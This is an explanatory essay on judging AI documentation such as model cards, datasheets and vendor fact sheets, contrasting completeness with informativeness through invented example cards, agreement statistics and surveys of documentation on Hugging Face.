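# Judging whether AI documentation is informative rather than merely complete

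## AI documentation and the difference between complete and informative

AI documentation is the written material that developers publish about a trained model, the data behind it, or a product that contains it. People who didn't build the system use this material to decide whether to adopt it, for which tasks and with what precautions. Most documentation follows a template, a fixed list of headings or questions with space for text under each. Templates make documents easier to compare and gaps easier to spot, but they have much less influence on what authors write in the spaces. Researchers who read the documents on public hubs (sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets) have often found vague text. A document can therefore be complete, with text in every space, and still tell readers little that helps them decide.

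### Model cards, datasheets, system cards and fact sheets

The best-known template is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- to two-page record that developers write and release with a model. The template has nine sections. "Model details" covers the developer, date, version, type and licence. "Intended use" covers the tasks and users the developers had in mind and the uses they consider out of scope. "Factors" covers the groups of people, instruments and conditions that might change how well the model works, and "metrics" covers the performance measures and the reasons for choosing them. Evaluation data and training data each have a section. "Quantitative analyses" gives the test results, split by each factor and by combinations of factors. The last two sections cover ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

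"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one of which describes a model that detects smiles in photographs and breaks down its errors by age and gender. A much larger share of the model's "smiling" predictions were wrong for older men than for other groups. A developer building an app to find cheerful holiday pictures could accept that, but one whose users span all ages might choose a different model or retrain this one with more pictures of older men.

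Mitchell and colleagues had a wide readership in mind: engineers who build on a model, organisations considering one, policymakers, and people whom its outputs affect and who may want a remedy. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) write in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that such readers want to know which uses the model supports, what performance to expect, and what ethical and safety effects might follow at scale. Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell (2022) acknowledge in Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* that it is hard to serve everyone with one document. Hugging Face's hub shows each model's descriptive file under the label "Model Card", but when Bhat and colleagues did their study, it did not check the file's content or structure at publication.

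A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The dataset's creators write the answers, ideally after reading all the questions before they collect anything, while they can still change the plan. The answers are mainly for people deciding whether the data suits their task. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not intend them as a checklist. They also said that a datasheet should not be treated as proof of what a dataset contains.

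System cards are the long reports that companies publish with their major models. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines them as descriptions of an AI system's properties and risks, and adds that people often call the same documents "model cards", even though a system includes more than the model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their leading models, Meta has 22 on the systems that rank content on Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for the same purpose, and Google mostly uses the term "model card". These documents are now much longer than Mitchell's two pages. Anthropic's September 2026 card for two models has more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summaries for readers who want only the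 main points.

The law now requires some of this documentation. California's SB 53, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the most compute-intensive models to publish, among other things, a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. All of this can go in a system card or model card. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to keeping model documentation for a narrower readership. According to *AI Act Documents*, a collection of texts on the EU's AI law, they provide the information to firms that build the model into their own products and, on request, to the EU's AI Office.

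Vendors fill in fact sheets for buyers who are deciding whether to purchase an AI product. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, expects vendors to complete its *FactSheet for AI Systems* during procurement, so that agencies have the technical information they need to understand and evaluate the product. The form has prompts on training data, current performance, bias and the conditions under which the product works poorly. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) count 23 open-ended questions in the form. They interviewed chief executives, product leads and marketing staff at vendors, as well as procurement specialists, IT managers and privacy officers in government. They report that the coalition reviews submitted forms mainly for completeness and leaves each government to interpret the answers.

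### What completeness measures

Completeness is the share of required fields in which a document contains any text:

completeness = required fields that contain text ÷ required fields

A field is one entry in the template, such as "training data". A short program can do the calculation quickly for a million documents, and two people who do it by hand will rarely get different results.

The result depends heavily on which fields the template's owner requires. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a voluntary draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out eight top-level fields for models but makes only one mandatory, the information that identifies the model. A document with only a name and version number would score 1 ÷ 1, or 100%, on that template, but 1 ÷ 9, or 11%, on a hub that required all nine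 of Mitchell's sections. The draft's more detailed default profile for models recommends training and evaluation information, but a document can conform without either.

Completeness also does not measure informativeness, which is how far a document changes what a reader can correctly believe or decide about the system. Amironesei and Dunietz treat informativeness and correctness as separate qualities, and advise writers to focus on what the audience will want to act on. This advice is a recommendation in their draft, so a document can conform without following it. They also warn that long, highly detailed documents can overwhelm people, so adding text can make a document more complete but less useful.

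### Two cards that both score 100%

The housing office in Eastmere, an invented town, has built a small model called RepairSort that sorts tenants' written repair requests into urgent and routine. The two model cards below, also invented, both have text in all nine of Mitchell's sections.

| Section | Informative card | Empty card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | RepairSort 1.2, a text classifier. Eastmere housing office, March 2026. | An advanced AI model built with modern deep learning. |
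| Intended use | Puts urgent requests at the top of the list for staff, who still read every request the same day. Not for refusing repairs. | Supports a wide range of text-processing needs. Users should confirm that it suits their purpose. |
| Factors | Length and language of the request. We tested length only. | Performance may vary with context. |
| Metrics | Share of urgent requests missed; share of routine requests marked urgent. | Standard industry metrics. |
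| Evaluation data | 4,000 requests from 2025. Two repair inspectors judged 400 of them urgent. | A representative set of held-out data. |
| Training data | 30,000 requests from 2021 to 2024, all in English. | Large, diverse, high-quality data. |
| Quantitative analyses | Missed 36 of 400 urgent requests (9%). For requests under ten words, missed 20 of 80 (25%). Marked 180 of 3,600 routine requests urgent (5%). | Strong results across all categories. |
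| Ethical considerations | A missed gas leak could kill someone, which is why staff read everything. | Fairness and safety are central to our work. |
| Caveats and recommendations | Test before use in other languages. | Like any AI system, the model may make mistakes. |

Both cards score 9 out of 9. Suppose the manager of a housing office in another town is considering RepairSort and reads the two cards with some questions in mind.

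| The manager's question | From the informative card | From the empty card |
|---|---|---|
| Is this card about the version I have? | Yes, if it is 1.2 | Cannot tell |
| How many urgent requests will it miss? | About 9 in 100, and 25 in 100 of the very short ones | Cannot tell |
| How many false alarms will my staff handle? | About 5 per 100 routine requests | Cannot tell |
| Can tenants write in Spanish? | Not without a test first | Cannot tell |
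| Can I stop reading the routine pile? | No, the developers assumed that staff read it | Cannot tell |
| Does it do worse for older tenants? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

The manager can also use the informative card to plan. If the office receives 1,000 requests a week, of which 100 are urgent, and they resemble the ones in the test, RepairSort will flag about 91 of the urgent requests and miss 9. It will also flag about 45 routine ones, so roughly a third of the 136 requests at the top of the list will be false alarms. The manager can then judge whether that is tolerable. Both cards leave the question about older tenants open, because how informative a card is depends on what the reader needs to know, and no two-page card covers everything.

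Deleting the empty card's text under "factors" and "quantitative analyses" would lower its completeness to 7 ÷ 9, or 78%. The manager would lose nothing and would arguably gain, since a blank under the test results is a plainer warning than the words "strong results".

### Specificity, falsifiability and honesty

Much of the difference between the two cards lies in their individual statements. A statement is specific to the extent that it describes this system and not others. Moving it into an unrelated model's card and seeing whether it still fits is a simple test. "Large, diverse, high-quality data" would fit in thousands of cards. Text like this, which authors reuse with little or no change, is called boilerplate. "30,000 requests from 2021 to 2024, all in English" would fit almost no other card. Specificity comes in degrees. For example, "requests from tenants" rules out most models but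 could still describe the data of any housing office.

A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation could show it to be wrong. Anyone with the 4,000 test requests could rerun RepairSort and find that it missed 60 urgent ones instead of 36. No result could refute "performance may vary with context", because both steady and erratic performance are compatible with it. Published documents often contain claims that fall between these two. In its system card of September 2026, Anthropic writes that its model Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all cyber evaluations" in the card, and names several of the tests. Lower scores for Mythos 5.1 on most of those evaluations would refute the claim. It is less clear whether a narrow lead would, because "substantially" has no number attached.

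An honest document matches what its authors knew, both in what it includes and in what it leaves out. It can still be false, because authors can be wrong in good faith. SB 53 makes a similar distinction. It forbids developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Honesty is the hardest of these properties to judge from the document alone, because it requires evidence of what the authors had seen, whereas a careful reader can assess specificity and falsifiability from the wording. When they proposed model cards, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they thought it unlikely that any standard format would soon prevent misleading accounts of a model's results.

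A statement can have some of these properties and lack others. "RepairSort 1.2 missed 8 of 400 urgent requests" is specific and falsifiable, but it is false, since the real number was 36. It would also be dishonest if its authors knew the real number, and merely careless if they had misread a spreadsheet. "RepairSort may misjudge some requests" is true and honest, but no observation could count against it. "RepairSort 1.2 grew out of Eastmere's deep commitment to its tenants" could hardly appear in another model's card, yet nobody could test it. "The model sorts each request in under an hour" is easy to test but fits nearly every text classifier. A card could also correctly report the overall miss rate of 9% while its authors knowingly left out the 25% rate for short requests. Each sentence in that card would be accurate, but the card would still mislead a town whose tenants mostly send text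 messages.

### Agreement and validity

To score documents on any of these properties, a reviewer needs a rubric, a written guide to what earns each score. The reviewer may be a person or an automated grader, meaning a language model instructed to apply the rubric. Either way, the scores can fail on agreement or validity. Agreement is how closely different graders' scores for the same documents match, and validity is whether a score measures the intended property.

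Reviewers can agree closely on a measure that is not valid. Two reviewers who treat every field of more than fifty words as informative will agree almost perfectly, but they will have measured length. Completeness has the same flaw as a measure of informativeness, since reviewers agree on it almost perfectly and both RepairSort cards score 100%. Low agreement, however, is a problem for validity. If two reviewers give the same card opposite verdicts on the same property, at least one of them is wrong, and a reader who sees a single score cannot tell which reviewer gave it. Checking validity requires evidence other than the scores, such as whether people who read the high-scoring cards can answer more questions about the models correctly.

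For agreement there are standard statistics, and three of them are common. Cohen's kappa applies when two graders sort documents into categories. It corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each sort 100 cards and each call half of them informative. They agree on 80 cards, calling 40 informative and 40 uninformative. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, both would have called 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cards informative and another 25% uninformative, so they would have agreed on 50% by chance. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved, which here is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, or 60%.

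The correction matters most when nearly all documents fall into one category, which is likely when most cards are vague. Suppose the reviewers each call only 10 of the 100 cards informative, and no card is on both lists. They still agree on 80% of the cards, even though they never agree that a card is informative. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

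When graders give numbers instead of categories, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between documents rather than from differences between graders or random error. A value near 1 means that a card's score depends on the card and hardly at all on who graded it. Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1, is less strict because it measures only how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It can therefore also compare scores with a different measure, such as readers' quiz results.

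Pearson's r and the intraclass correlation can differ sharply on the same scores. Suppose one reviewer gives five cards 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of ten, and a more generous reviewer gives them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Pearson's r is 1, because the second reviewer's scores are always two points higher. One version of the intraclass correlation counts that constant difference as disagreement. The variance between cards is 2.5 and the variance between the reviewers' averages is 2, so this version gives 2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 2), or about 0.56. Another version ignores constant differences and would give 1, so a study needs to name the version it used. If a hub accepted only cards that scored 6 or more, the strict reviewer would accept one of the five and the generous reviewer three.

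## What studies of public hubs found in the fields

Bhat and colleagues surveyed published model cards and wanted to judge how well each one covered its topics, for example whether it described the model's scope accurately and clearly. Their raters often disagreed about the same document, and the team struggled to define the levels of a quality scale. They settled for yes-or-no questions about whether a document covers a topic at all. Raters could answer these more consistently, but a "yes" did not mean that the information was thorough or correct.

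Most later researchers have also checked whether fields contain text, usually with a program instead of human readers. As a result, there is plenty of evidence about how often developers fill in a field, but much less about what readers can learn from the text.

### 132 documents read by hand

Bhat and colleagues collected 132 documents from four sources. Fifty were model cards on Hugging Face, which they sampled from the 370 models with more than 5,000 downloads a month. Another 24 came from GitHub, a code-sharing site, where the developers chose to use the model card format. Companies that offer models as online services had published 28 more. The remaining 30, also from GitHub, described models without mentioning model cards and served as a baseline.

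The team turned Mitchell's template into 22 questions, such as whether the document explains scenarios for using the model. A document got a "yes" if it contained any relevant information. Raters ignored linked papers unless the document made clear what a reader would find there. Six people tried an early version of the questions on the same ten documents, and the team reworked those that caused disagreement. After further trials, one author rated the whole collection.

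Eighteen of the 22 topics appeared in fewer than half of the documents. The exceptions were the model's type, its date or version, its intended uses and the kind of input it suits. Only 32% of the documents described uses that the developers considered out of scope, and 35% discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with ethical problems, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support the discussion.

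Company cards had the highest coverage on 11 of the 22 questions, and the GitHub model cards on eight. The Hugging Face cards covered about as much as the baseline documents, even though the hub labeled them "Model Cards". Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. The cards for the most popular models were no fuller than the others, and Hugging Face staff had written at least four of them for the developers.

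Many of the "yes" answers were given for very little information. More than half of the documents gave some idea of the data a model was for, but most of these descriptions were vague. One card, for example, described its model as Dutch but didn't specify what kind of Dutch text it could handle. The ethics sections were just as uneven. Two Salesforce cards both count as discussing ethics. In one, the company wrote that it had tried "to avoid bias and other ethical risks by not including demographic data", but did not explain which data it meant, why leaving them out would help, or whether anyone had checked the model for unfair results. In the other, for a model called CTRL, it named an outside organisation that had evaluated the model before release and described its own steps against misuse.

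Of the 132 documents, 45 linked to an academic paper without summarising its key information. Of those 45, 37 were model cards, which are supposed to put the essentials in one place. The papers may well contain the missing details, so the survey probably understates what a patient expert could find out. It more fairly reflects what a housing manager would learn, since few managers will search a research paper for an error rate.

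### Model cards and dataset cards counted by program

Reading by hand limits a survey to a few hundred documents. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used a program to examine every model card on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. The hub had 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The program sorted the sections of each card into types by looking for keywords in their headings and text. For example, it classified a section that mentioned CO2 as being about environmental impact. The share of cards with each type of section varied widely.

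| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Cards were short, averaging 191 words across the hub, 384 for the 1,000 most downloaded models and 521 for the top 100. Most developers skipped limitations, but when a card in the top 1,000 had a limitations section, it averaged 151 words, nearly as long as the average training section (168 words) and much longer than the average environmental section (68 words). The share of cards with a limitations section was falling by almost 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section was rising by about 0.2.

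Liang and colleagues also used topic modelling, which groups sentences with similar wording, to analyse what the sections contained. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections had sentences about results. Those sections came from about 4% of all cards, but the true share of cards reporting how well the model did must be higher, because the program deleted tables, a natural place for test results, before analysing the text. Of the limitations sections, 30.1% discussed the data and 27.2% the model. Some contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production", which urges caution without explaining when the model fails. Disclaimers appeared in 11.6% of limitations sections overall but in 89.2% of those for the top 100 models.

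*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) is the equivalent survey for datasets. On 16 March 2023, Hugging Face had 24,065 datasets. Of these, 14,011 (58%) had a dataset card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (31%) had a card with any content. Those 7,433 datasets accounted for 95% of downloads.

Yang and colleagues used a stricter rule than keyword search. Their program looked for the exact headings in Hugging Face's dataset template and checked for text underneath. For comparison, they applied a looser version to datasets on GitHub, which has no such template.

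| Section | Hugging Face | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Additional information (licence, citation, credits) | 58% | 62% |
| Description | 46% | 62% |
| Structure (format, fields, splits) | 34% | 9% |
| Creation (motivation, collection) | 15% | 8% |
| Considerations for using the data (biases, limitations) | 8% | 2% |

The large difference for structure suggests that a template influences what authors write about, although the two columns come from different matching rules. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) is consistent with this. It compared several repositories and found that documentation was most complete on average for Hugging Face's datasets and least complete for those of UCI, a much older university archive. But all the sampled Hugging Face datasets had been updated since the start of 2021, and none of the UCI ones had, so newer habits may explain the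 gap as well as the template does.

In the dataset survey, the section on considerations for using the data took up 2.1% of the words in the 100 most downloaded cards. Yang and colleagues write in their discussion that about 2% of cards contain the section, but the figure in their own table is 8%. They seem to have confused the share of words with the share of cards.

Popular datasets had much fuller cards. Of the 100 most downloaded, 86% had all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Five doctoral students also graded a sample of 150 cards from 0 to 5 on several aspects. The average was 2.92 for describing the dataset, 2.48 for comprehensiveness, 1.21 for explaining the preprocessing and 1.14 for guidance on using the data. A 1 meant "minimal, vague content" and a 3 meant moderately satisfactory, so even the highest average fell just short of moderately satisfactory.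 The grades also depended on coverage, because a card had to cover all the subsections in detail to earn a 5, and a missing topic scored 0. A low average can therefore reflect vague text, missing text or both.

### Placeholders and copied text

These surveys date from when the hub was much smaller. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had 2.67 million public models by 28 February 2026. Newer studies have covered more models, and some have tried to separate what developers wrote from text that came from the template or another card.

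*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) used data from June 2024, when the hub had about 700,000 models. The study covered the 456,545 that were ready to use, for example because the hub offered a code sample for loading them. Of these, 15.9% had a documented evaluation, 2.2% had documented risks or limitations, and 0.7% had documented carbon emissions. About 0.1% had all three.

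The percentages are shares of models, with a model that has no card counted as lacking every section. Recalculated on that basis, the October 2022 figures from Liang and colleagues would be about 7% each for evaluation and limitations. Evaluation sections seem to have become more common and risk sections rarer, but the comparison is rough because the newer study left out models that were not ready to use and had a stricter rule for what counts as text.

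Some software libraries create a card from Hugging Face's template and leave lines such as "More information needed" where the developer should write. A program that accepts any text will treat such a line as a filled field, so Chakraborti and colleagues deleted these lines before counting. They also deleted a stock sentence saying that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model", which reads as advice but mentions no specific risk and would fit any model on the hub. After this cleaning, they found that risk documentation was much rarer than Liang and colleagues had reported, even when they compared only models with cards. They did not report how many cards had untouched placeholders, so the size of the problem can only be inferred from the lower total.

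Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) measured copying directly in *RiskRAG*. They downloaded 461,181 model cards in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, misuse and similar topics. They found at least one such section in 64,116 cards, or 14%. In 96% of those cards, the risk section was an exact duplicate of the one in another card. That left 2,672 different texts, about one for every 173 cards downloaded.

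The 64,116 cards far outnumber the roughly 10,000 models that Chakraborti and colleagues had counted as having risk documentation a month earlier. Some of the difference arises because Rao and colleagues searched for more kinds of section and included models that were not ready for use. Placeholders probably account for some of it too, since a search by heading would count them. Because every copy of a placeholder is identical, they would also be counted as duplicates, so the 96% probably includes many cards whose developers never copied anything on purpose.

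Copied text can also be accurate. Many models on the hub are derivatives, made by training an existing model further or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. A compressed model is likely to share most of the original's limitations, and repeating them is better than leaving them out. Copying is riskier when a developer has retrained the model for a new purpose, since the training may have removed old weaknesses and added others. An exact match between two cards doesn't show whether the copied text is still accurate.

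Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, followed documentation from parent models to their derivatives across 1.86 million models. About 67% of the models had a card, and the median card was 238 words long. A parent's card was roughly twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues read this as a drift towards minimal documentation as models pass from one developer to the next.

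The 30% figure counts only cards that contain one telltale phrase. Other software may generate cards without that phrase, and a developer may add useful text to a generated card without removing the phrase. Generated text can also be informative. Liang and colleagues found that 542 of the 639 environmental sections in their data came from two model-building tools and matched the tools' templates exactly. The wording was boilerplate, but the tools record the emissions from training, which many developers would not have measured themselves.

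### Fields that software fills and fields that authors fill

Counts from 2026 show a similar split between what software can supply and what only the developer knows. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, studied 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool that gathers information from each model's page into an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable inventory of the model's identity, licence, data, limitations and links. The tool also scores the inventory for completeness.

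Every inventory had all of its required fields, but the fields for limitations, safety risks, environmental information and meaningful descriptions were often weak or missing. The required fields cover only the minimal structure needed to identify a model, much like the single mandatory field in the US draft standard. Their presence is evidence that the tool works, but hardly any evidence about the developers' writing.

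Dataset metadata follows the same pattern. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) tabulates it for 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face. The identifier, creation date and download count, which the hub can record by itself, are present for 100% of the datasets. The task the dataset suits is present for 12.9% and the language for 10.2%. Some gaps are legitimate, because a collection of photographs may have no language to declare. A fill rate doesn't distinguish fields that don't apply from fields the author ignored.

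Other work supports the finding that risk and ethics fields are less complete than technical ones. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) uses a benchmark of model and dataset cards in which fields on safety, ethics and performance contribute almost nothing to the completeness of the model cards. The dataset cards are more complete, mainly because of their technical details. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier count of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which 14% disclosed their training data, 18% had information on bias and 32% specified a licence.

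### What fill rates can and cannot show

How often developers document risks depends heavily on who is counting and how.

| Study | Data from | What the researchers counted | Rule for a "yes" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | 2022 | 132 documents | A reader found any discussion of ethics or bias | 35% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 model cards | Keywords in a heading or text indicated limitations | 17.4% |
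| Yang and colleagues | March 2023 | 7,433 dataset cards | Text under the exact template heading | 8% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models | A risk section with text other than known placeholders | 2.2% |
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 model cards | A section on any of several risk topics | 14% |

This table can't be read from top to bottom as a decline, because the rows differ in what they count as risk, whether they include models without cards in the total, and how they detect a section. A keyword search can pick up a passing mention, while an exact match will miss a frank account of a model's weaknesses under an unusual heading. The sample matters just as much. Over 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards behind *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covered evaluation metrics, while 15.4% of cards in the survey of the whole hub had an evaluation section.

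Averages over a whole hub also give a lot of weight to models that hardly anyone uses. Wu and colleagues started with 967,002 models that were at least six months old and above a minimum size, and only 7% of them had two or more likes. Among that 7%, the popular models had longer cards, with more code examples and more links to code and papers. Someone choosing among well-known models will therefore find fuller cards than the averages suggest. This doesn't show that those cards are more informative, because word counts and link counts also measure only the presence of content.

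There is still a strong case for fill rates. A program can measure them across a whole hub, whereas one member of Bhat's team had to read all 132 documents. They are repeatable, and several of these teams have published their code or data, so others can apply the same rule to a later snapshot and see what has changed. They are also hard to dispute, because a developer can't complain that a reviewer undervalued an empty field, as they could with a paragraph on limitations.

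Large counts also reveal patterns that careful reading of a few documents would miss. Among 7,092 models with openly available training data, Chakraborti and colleagues found that the odds of documenting risks were about 2.5 times as high for models that also documented an evaluation, after allowing for factors such as model size and the developer's team. Among 789 models entered in a public ranking of language models, however, each standard deviation of extra accuracy went with 53% lower odds of documenting risks. This second result rests on fewer than 70 models with any risk documentation, and the researchers did not try to judge the quality of the documentation in either analysis.

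A fill rate is most useful as an upper limit. If a program finds text about limitations in 17.4% of cards, then at most 17.4% can inform a reader about them, plus any cards whose limitations sections the program missed. Removing placeholders and duplicates lowers the limit toward the true figure, but it can't establish how many of the remaining cards are specific, testable or honest. The empty RepairSort card would still count as covering ethics, because "Fairness and safety are central to our work" is not on any list of placeholders and need not be an exact copy of another card's text.

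## Why authors fill in fields without informing the reader

Fill rates show how often developers write something, but not why so much of it is uninformative. The most direct evidence comes from Kuehnert and colleagues, who scored completed forms and interviewed people who write and read them. They collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the GovAI Coalition by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from government agencies.

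### What vendors wrote on 39 forms

Two of the researchers scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit. The rubric gives 1 point for minimal disclosure, 2 for partial and 3 for substantive. They applied it to intended use, governance, training data and evaluation. For each topic, they read the answers most likely to contain relevant information, scored them separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

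Vendors did best on intended use, where 16 of the 39 forms earned the top mark. Many of these clearly described a task, such as helping staff process permits. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest mark, 10 got the middle one, and 7 got the highest.

| Score for training data | What the rubric looks for | What a vendor disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No real information about the data or the training | In-house and commercial datasets "collected with proprietary methods" (a tool that detects objects in cities) |
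| 2 | General information that lets a reader draw inferences | Web pages that the vendor's government customers had already published (a chatbot for residents) |
| 3 | Specific information about the data and methods | A random sample of text from free personal accounts, without identifying details (a writing assistant) |

Even the top mark sets a modest standard. The writing assistant's answer, as the researchers quote it, gives no quantity, dates or languages.

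Answers about performance were worse. Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy without a number. No form earned a 3. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and another gave its precision as 79.5% against a target of 90%. A buyer can't interpret either number without knowing which questions were in the test. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so an outsider couldn't repeat the tests. Another vendor answered the performance question with a 70 to 90 percent reduction in the time it takes to write a report, which may matter a great deal to a buyer but doesn't show how often the reports are wrong.

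The vendors in this sample chose to take part in a disclosure initiative, so other vendors may well disclose less. The scorers were experts in AI evaluation, and a procurement officer without that background might learn even less from the same answers.

### The reasons vendors gave

Many vendors saw the form as marketing. The coalition puts completed forms in a searchable registry, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product there. Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist in a small city said they cared about how a product solves a problem, not how it works. Vendors also risk little by answering vaguely, because the coalition mainly checks that forms are complete. Vendors who want to join must submit a form early on, and a form full of sales language meets that requirement.

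Vendors also worried about competitors. They assumed that public-records laws would expose anything they gave to a government, and one warned that it "could get right into your competitor's hands". They regarded their prompts, internal rules of thumb and training methods as trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to be vague about methods, but a weaker reason to withhold an error rate. An error rate reveals almost nothing about how a product works, although a rival could use a bad one in a sales pitch.

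Legal exposure was a further concern, especially for small firms without legal staff. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes the same problem in other safety-critical industries, where lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing because opponents in a lawsuit can obtain the records. The paper cites *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a case about a car's fuel tank, as one a company lost after discussing a risk internally. It concludes that companies will tend to suppress such records unless rules require them and outsiders examine them. A cautious lawyer would favor a sentence like "performance may vary with context", which fills the risk field without admitting any particular risk.

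Some vendors didn't have the information. Many build their products on models from other companies, which don't tell them what the models were trained on. Several interviewees wanted the form to offer standard answers for the most common models. But a vendor can still test its finished product, whoever made the model inside it, so reliance on other companies explains the missing information about training data better than the missing test results.

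In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers who publish and document generative models (which produce text, images or other content) on open platforms. The developers were unsure what to report, how to measure it, and whether they or someone else in the chain from the original model to the final product was responsible for the documentation. Earlier studies, according to Tang and colleagues, had mostly found that practitioners knew what to write but lacked the time or support. Generative models can be harder to measure than RepairSort, whose developers can count its mistakes because it does one task. A model that writes essays, code and medical advice has no single error rate, and experts disagree about how to measure qualities such as bias.

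Authors also need time and support to write informative documentation. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), a review of earlier research, found that people sometimes cut corners under time pressure, and that they give documentation less priority when their employers don't clearly reward it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that good documentation of continuing model tests now counts towards some practitioners' performance targets, but also reports worries that documentation could become an exercise in compliance. Whether a target helps probably depends on how the employer measures it, since a manager who counts filled fields will reward boilerplate.

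None of these reasons requires an intention to deceive. Kuehnert and colleagues explicitly avoid inferring bad faith from the forms, and several vendors they interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation.

### Vague answers as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues also argue that a vague form can still be useful. They see the FactSheet as the start of a relationship in which a vendor discloses more as trust grows. One vendor, asked when its product works poorly, wrote that results "totally depend on the use case". An agency can respond by describing its own use and asking what to expect. Another vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review, so an agency can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but sincere answer because it "felt safe in the relationship". The researchers advise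 governments to use the form to prepare for such conversations, and to judge quality through audits, trials and their own tests. They also advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the form alone.

This advice is sensible for a buyer who can question the vendor, but it doesn't help someone who downloads a model from a hub and has only the card, or a resident who wants to know how a city's chatbot works. It also assumes that officials know which questions to ask, and both groups of interviewees acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical answers. The evidence for the argument comes from interviews. The researchers did not compare what agencies knew before and after these conversations, or test whether a vague answer leads to a better conversation than a blank would.

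### Silence when readers can check claims

Two results from economics help explain when readers should expect informative documents. The first, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, concerns sellers who can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check what they say.

Suppose five vendors sell tools like RepairSort, and the tools miss 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of urgent requests. Buyers know the five rates but not which vendor has which. If every vendor stays silent, buyers will assume the average of 15% for each. The vendors at 5% and 10% can do better by publishing their rates. Buyers then know that the silent vendors average 20%, so the vendor at 15% publishes too. That raises the average of the last two to 22.5%, so the vendor at 20% also publishes. Only the vendor at 25% is left, and buyers can work out its rate from its silence.

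Economists call this process unravelling. It implies that readers should take silence as bad news when an author could easily have disclosed a good result. They should treat vague answers the same way, because a vendor who writes "misses very few requests" hasn't told buyers where it ranks among the five.

The argument holds only if readers can check claims, authors have the information and can share it easily, and readers notice what is missing and hold it against the author. AI documents rarely meet all of these conditions.

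| Condition | Model on a public hub | Product for a government buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Readers can check the claim | Often, if they have both the model and the test data | Rarely, because vendors test on private data |
| The author has the information | Not always, if the author adapted someone else's model | Not always, if the product contains another company's model |
| Disclosure costs the author little | Usually, for tests the author has already run | Often not, because of competitors and legal exposure |
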